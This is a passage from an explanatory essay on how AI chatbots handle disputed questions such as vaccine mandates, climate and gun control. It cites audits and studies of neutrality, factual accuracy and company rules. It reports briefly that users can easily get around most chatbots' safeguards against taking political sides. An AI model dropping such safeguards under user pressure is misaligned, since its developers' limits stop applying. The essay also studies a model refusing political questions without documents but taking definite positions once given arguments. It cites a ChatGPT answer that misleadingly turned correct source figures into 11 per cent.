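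Expert agreement on the facts about vaccines doesn't determine whether employers should require them. Employer vaccine mandates were one of the 21 issues on which all five models in Triedman and Shmatikov's full test gave nearly unanimous answers. A vaccine's safety matters, but so do employees' rights and the risk in a particular workplace, and medical studies can't show how much weight each should have. If an assistant is as certain about mandates as it is about whether vaccines cause autism, it is wrongly treating mandates as a question that experts can settle.

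Some of the climate answers in the EBU's audit also mixed value judgments with factual findings. A German broadcaster objected when Gemini attributed several claims to its news programme without linking to any reports, including that it is crucial to limit the rise in temperatures and that slowing climate change requires a drastic and rapid cut in emissions to zero. The complaint about attribution is fair. Calling it "crucial" to limit warming is a value judgment, but the need to cut net carbon dioxide emissions to about zero to halt warming is a finding of climate science, which an assistant should be free to state. If a developer responded to such complaints by softening both claims, the answer would become less accurate.

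Oversimplification can also make strong evidence look weak. In another answer, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, which is 11 per cent. It copied both numbers correctly from its source, but researchers had recorded 219 disasters and had enough information to study only 29 in detail. Climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86 per cent. That percentage can't be assumed to hold for all 219 disasters, because the 29 may not be typical.

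### Company rules and what tests of neutrality miss

AI companies have published rules for answering disputed questions. Anthropic asks Claude to give several perspectives where consensus is lacking. Meta's stated aim, quoted by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, is for Llama 4 to "articulate both sides of a contentious issue" and not favour some views over others.

These aims would sometimes lead to different answers. Vaccines are contentious in that many people argue about them, so Meta's sentence, taken literally, could mean presenting both sides of whether they cause autism. Anthropic's rule wouldn't require this, because the evidence has produced a consensus. Presenting "both sides" also suits gun control poorly, because Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six views on it.

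A model's answers also depend on how its developer trained it to handle politics. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* reports on political quizzes given to seven chatbots. It notes that most have safeguards against taking sides, but that users can easily get around them, except in Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.

Tests of political neutrality check only part of what the rules require. In the Model Slant study by Westwood and colleagues (2025), people compared pairs of answers and judged which way they leaned. A vague, centrist answer can do well on such a test while leaving out most of the views that people hold, and an answer that describes several of those views vividly may seem more slanted. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared perceived neutrality with coverage of views for seven models on 15 questions. Models that covered more views tended to seem less neutral,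 with a correlation of −0.41. With only seven models, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about a third of the time, so the case for distinguishing neutrality from coverage rests more on the reasoning above than on this result.

Judgments of slant are also weak evidence of whether an answer is true. An answer can be polite to both parties and still give the wrong voting deadline. Readers may even see a correct answer about vaccines or the climate as slanted if one party's supporters reject the evidence.

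Tests that give a model no documents can miss how it behaves when it searches the web. Triedman and Shmatikov found that Claude Opus 4, when given nothing to read, often refused to take a position on political issues, including 83 per cent of the time on gun control and 74 per cent on reparations for slavery. Once the researchers supplied arguments, the refusals disappeared, even when each side had the same number. A model that seems cautious in a test without documents could therefore give a user with web search a definite opinion on gun control, based on whichever pages the search returned.
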